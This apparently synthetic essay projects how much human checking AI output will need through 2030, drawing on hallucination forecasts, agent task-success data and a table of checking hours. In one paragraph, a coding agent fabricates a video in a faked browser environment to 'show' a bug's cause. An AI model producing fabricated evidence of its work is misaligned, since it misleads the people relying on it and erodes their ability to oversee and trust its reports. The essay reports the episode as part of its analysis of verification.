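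In the model, people can check more when tools reveal mistakes sooner, which reduces t, or when practice on simulated tasks raises S. Catalini, Hui and Wu think that enough investment in such tools and practice could prevent a "hollow economy", which produces a great deal of output but little of real use. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the model, is more rigid than the model itself and describes human checking time as fixed by biology.

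### The case for automated checking

One of the best arguments against Catalini, Hui and Wu's forecast comes from their own model. If AI can also verify work, the cost to verify becomes the lower of what a person would charge and a constant divided by computing power. As computing power grows, the second amount approaches zero and every task becomes cheap to check. They call this an illusion, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. They represent the problem with a penalty that multiplies the rate at which agents drift from people's intentions. They assume that this multiplier is much greater than 1 but do not measure it.

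The tests with planted errors suggest that the penalty can be large. Six AI reviewers all missed the same 16.7% of errors, far more than chance would explain, though at least one reviewer caught each of the others. For checking whether a source exists, the multiplier should be close to 1, meaning almost no penalty, because a database doesn't depend on a model's memory. The objection is therefore stronger for long arguments than for lookups.

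Some products can tolerate errors. Raza Habib, co-founder of the AI company Humanloop, told Fortune (2024) that hallucination does not have to be solved for AI to be useful. A search engine, for example, gives people a list of links to choose from, so one bad link does little harm.

An engineer's experience illustrates both sides of the disagreement. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which code change had caused a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex supplied a video that appeared to show the bug arriving with a particular change. Luu discovered only by trying to reproduce the bug by hand that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. Its next answer was correct. Luu still considered the exercise a huge time saver and began using agents much more.

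People already leave a lot of AI output unchallenged. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. These figures exclude any checking they did outside ChatGPT.

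Both sides therefore expect people to check a smaller share of AI output, but they disagree about how much of the unchecked output will be wrong.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The AI researcher Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against it. According to Marcus, Suleyman then defined "largely eliminated" as models being wrong 20% of the time. In *AI gets accurate*, Crovitz described the exchange and predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024.

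O'Brien (2023) reports two other forecasts in *Tech experts are starting to doubt*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the problem to be in a "much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years. The linguist Emily Bender said it wasn't fixable, and that the remaining failures would probably be more obscure and so harder to notice. In April 2024, Habib told Fortune the problem would be solved within a year.

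| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Suleyman: largely eliminated by 2025 | Wrong in the ordinary sense; depends on the test at a 20% threshold |
| Crovitz: models begin to stop in 2024 | Too vague to score |
| Altman: much better by mid-2025 | Right about the direction, but too early |
| Habib: solved by April 2025 | Wrong |
| Bender: not fixable | Right that errors remain, but without a threshold |
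| Bender: remaining errors more obscure | Mostly right |

The biomedical reference test is the clearest test of the forecasts that gave dates. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, when Habib's year ended, and fabricated 38.1% of its responses. GPT-5.2 was no better in December. GPT-5.5 was the first of OpenAI's main models to get below Suleyman's 20%, in April 2026, so the optimists were about a year early on this test. On legal drafting, one GPT-4o release had already reached 1.23% in 2024, so whether Suleyman was right depends on the test used.

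Bender's claim that the problem can't be fixed is hard to test because any error rate above zero is consistent with it. Even Claude Fable 5.1, which invented no sections of Thai law, did not always cite the right ones. Her more specific forecast has held up better, since models still invent references most often on obscure subjects, and they still cite real sources that don't support the text even though they invent fewer references than before.

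Suleyman later predicted that agents would work consistently after two more generations of models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed*. That generation has arrived, but agents are still far from consistent on long tasks.

### How often agents finish longer tasks

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (*Research acceleration*, November 2026). Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). All these figures are for work without human intervention.

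Some of the increase may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, raising monitoring's share from 20% to 50% would lift the overall success rate from 36% to 52%, even if the agents did not improve.

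A much broader study found slower progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output on over 3,000 kinds of text-based task from people with experience of the relevant jobs. An output counted as a success if a manager would accept it as minimally sufficient without edits. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

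The average success rate fell only slightly as tasks got longer, from 60% to 52% when tasks were ten times as long. At OpenAI, success fell from 46% to 35% when tasks doubled in length, which is about five times as steep a decline when measured by the odds of success. Both results could be right, because the tasks and the methods of judging them differ. If the smaller decline applies, a task's length is a poor guide to whether somebody needs to check the output.

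A firm that wants good work will have to check and edit more than a firm that wants adequate work. For a task of three and a half hours, the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted imply that about 59% of outputs were minimally sufficient, 48% were at least average and 25% were superior. These figures cover all the models they tested, including old and small ones.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years. If this continues, the failure rate on three-to-four-hour tasks will fall from 35% in late 2025 to between 8% and 12% in late 2030. OpenAI's failure rate fell from 77% to 54% in seven months. At that pace, it would halve about every 14 months and reach about 5% by October 2030. Two data points are a weak basis for a four-year forecast, and Mertens and colleagues regard even their slower extrapolation as optimistic.

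At these rates, a lot of work would still be worth checking. A 50-minute review costs $20 at the $24 an hour used earlier. If 5% of the work is bad and reviews catch 90% of the bad work, reviewing saves money when a failure costs more than about $440.

### Why unaided work still needs checking

"Unaided" means that nobody stepped in while the agent was working, but somebody still has to check whether the work is good. If agents complete 46 of 100 tasks unaided, the person who delegated the tasks has to identify the other 54, some of which may look finished.

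In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier examined the agents' work to determine success rates, which covered only tasks with a clear outcome. Even among successful tasks of four to eight hours from the previous six months, more than half had needed at least one human intervention. The classifier's verdicts are useful for measuring progress, but they do not show that a particular result is safe to use.

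AI work can still need a lot of checking after it looks complete. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from one of its internal models, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that relied on it, and revised fourteen more. A single mistake can affect several pieces of agent work, so checking them one at a time may give people too much confidence in the whole set.

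The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request, but humans still supervised it. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Reviews could become much shorter if more tasks end with a decision like this and engineers can trust the tests.

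Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise. Experts may therefore have the most output to check, as well as being the best able to check it.

### A projection to 2030

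Our own projection estimates only checking time, which is the volume of output multiplied by the share that people check and the minutes per check. If volume doubles every year, the average checking time per unit of output has to halve every year for the total to stay level, falling to a sixteenth after four years.

Suppose an organisation commissions 1,000 reports in 2026, each with forty references and forty cited claims. It also gives agents 1,000 pieces of work that would each take a person three hours. Longer projects count as several pieces, so growth in the length of tasks is part of the growth in volume. We assume that volume grows at the same rate for reports and agent work:

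| Assumption | 2026 | 2030, low | 2030, middle | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in volume | | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 3-fold |
| Source exists: share checked | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Source exists: minutes per check | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Source supports claim: share checked | 10% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Source supports claim: minutes per check | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent work is sound: share checked | 70% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
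| Agent work is sound: minutes per check | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The low growth rate is close to what has happened in ordinary work. Code submitted by a typical regular contributor grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 a year between early 2024 and mid-2026, and arXiv submissions grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

Agent use at OpenAI is growing far faster than in any of our cases. The median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Some used up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Spending is a poor measure of how much output people need to check, and few organisations work like OpenAI, so we set the high case at threefold growth.

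For existence checks, we assume that in 2030 software looks up every reference and a person sees only the ones it can't settle. These are harder, so each takes five minutes to check instead of one. The best checker described earlier wrongly flagged 3.7% of good references. A second, different checker that cleared nine tenths of those flags would leave about 0.4% of good references flagged, close to the middle case. In the high case, the second checker clears only about half of the flags.

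For claims, the low and middle cases assume that software reads most sources and finds the relevant passages. The high case assumes no improvement, because many sources remain behind paywalls or the software's judgements remain unreliable. The shares of references and claims that people check in 2026 are guesses. Most readers check fewer than assumed, and a careful law firm checks them all.

The 2026 figures for agent work have a little more support. In OpenAI's GDPval test, reviewing a task took a little over a quarter as long as doing it, which suggests about 50 minutes for a three-hour task. The 2026 share of agent work that people review is close to the 68% of code changes that received a human review at the company described earlier. The 2030 figures are judgements about how much this reviewing could fall as agents, tests and summaries improve.

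These are the resulting hours of checking per year:

| Kind of check | 2026 | 2030, low | 2030, middle | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the source exists | 133 | 17 | 267 | 5,400 |
| Whether it supports the claim | 333 | 101 | 1,280 | 27,000 |
| Whether the agent's work is sound | 583 | 169 | 2,400 | 47,250 |
| Total | 1,050 | 287 | 3,947 | 79,650 |

In the middle case, the volume of agent work grows sixteenfold and the total time people spend checking it almost quadruples. The average checking time per piece, including pieces nobody checks, falls from 35 minutes to nine. It would have to fall to about two minutes to keep the total from growing.

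The organisation may still be much better off, because total checking time can rise while the checking needed for a given amount of work falls. In 2026, it spends 583 hours checking agent work, about 19% of the 3,000 hours people would have needed to do that work. In the middle case for 2030, it spends 2,400 hours checking, or 5% of the 48,000 hours people would have needed.

The high case is better understood as the amount of checking needed to keep today's habits than as a forecast of what people will do. It would take about 44 full-time staff, each working 1,800 hours a year. An organisation that kept its checking at 1,050 hours would do just over 1% of that checking. Its checking hours would look stable while nearly all the output went unchecked, much as Catalini, Hui and Wu expect.

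### Which assumption matters most

Doubling the volume, the share checked or the minutes per check would double the total. The assumption that matters most is therefore the one with the widest plausible range. Starting from the middle case, we changed one assumption at a time for all three kinds of check:

| Assumption changed | Total hours with low value | Total hours with high value |
|---|---|---|
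| Growth in volume | 1,249 | 19,980 |
| Share checked | 1,280 | 10,933 |
| Minutes per check | 2,827 | 5,867 |

Growth in volume affects the total most, changing it by a factor of 16 between the low and high growth values, because growth compounds over four years. The share checked changes the total by a factor of 8.5, and minutes per check by a factor of only 2.1. For existence checks alone, the share checked matters slightly more than growth in volume, since false alarms could vary twentyfold between good and poor software.

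If the volume of AI output doubles yearly and a useful checking tool arrives a year late, people will have twice as much to check when it arrives. The optimistic forecasts of 2023 and 2024 were off by at least that much.

The three assumptions may not be independent. Better automated checking makes AI work cheaper to use, so people may commission more of it. If so, the volume of work would grow faster as the share that people check falls, and the total they check would fall less than the table shows. But if checking stays slow, some organisations will stop commissioning work they can't check, which makes the high case less likely.

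### Signs to look for

If the assumptions change at a steady yearly rate, the three cases will be easy to tell apart by the end of 2028:

| End of 2028 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume compared with 2026 | 2.25 times | 4 times | 9 times |
| Human time per reference, existence | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Human time per cited claim, support | 7 seconds | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
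| Human time per three-hour piece of agent work | 8 minutes | 18 minutes | 35 minutes |

These are averages over all output, so an organisation can calculate them by dividing its total checking hours by the number of items it received. Few organisations record these hours today, but public tests and audits can give earlier, less direct evidence.

For references, the low case would be supported if, by the end of 2027, a checker left people no more than one reference in a thousand to settle, including in fields with poor databases. About one in 200 would fit the middle case, and one in 50 the high case. A repeat of the audits of published papers should also show a falling rate of false references.

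Repeating the citation tests with new search models would be the most useful way to judge which case is likely for claims. If at least 95% of cited pages support the text by the end of 2028, the low case will look plausible. A rate between 80% and 95% would fit the middle case. If the rate is still below 80%, as it was for every model in the table of citation support, people will have little reason to check fewer claims than they do now.

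For agent work, OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks should be about 71% in October 2027 if the recent pace continues. If failures fall only as fast as Mertens and colleagues found, the success rate will be a little under 60%, which would support the high case. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Doing so would support the low case only if people also spend much less time reviewing the results. Mertens and colleagues' forecast of 80% to 95% success on most text-based tasks can also be checked by the end of 2029.

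Checking hours could fall because agents have become reliable or because people review less of their work. In the low case, the share of agent work that people review falls from 70% to 26% by late 2028. If reviewers choose work at random and catch every failure in it, about 16 failures per hundred pieces of work escape review today, given OpenAI's current failure rate of 54%. In late 2028, about 12 per hundred would escape if failures keep falling at OpenAI's recent pace, and about 24 would escape if they fall at the pace Mertens and colleagues found.

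The volume of work would have grown 2.25-fold by then, so for every hundred pieces of work in 2026, the number of failures that escape checking would rise from 16 to either 27 or 55. Organisations would need to keep checking random samples of the unreviewed work to know which.
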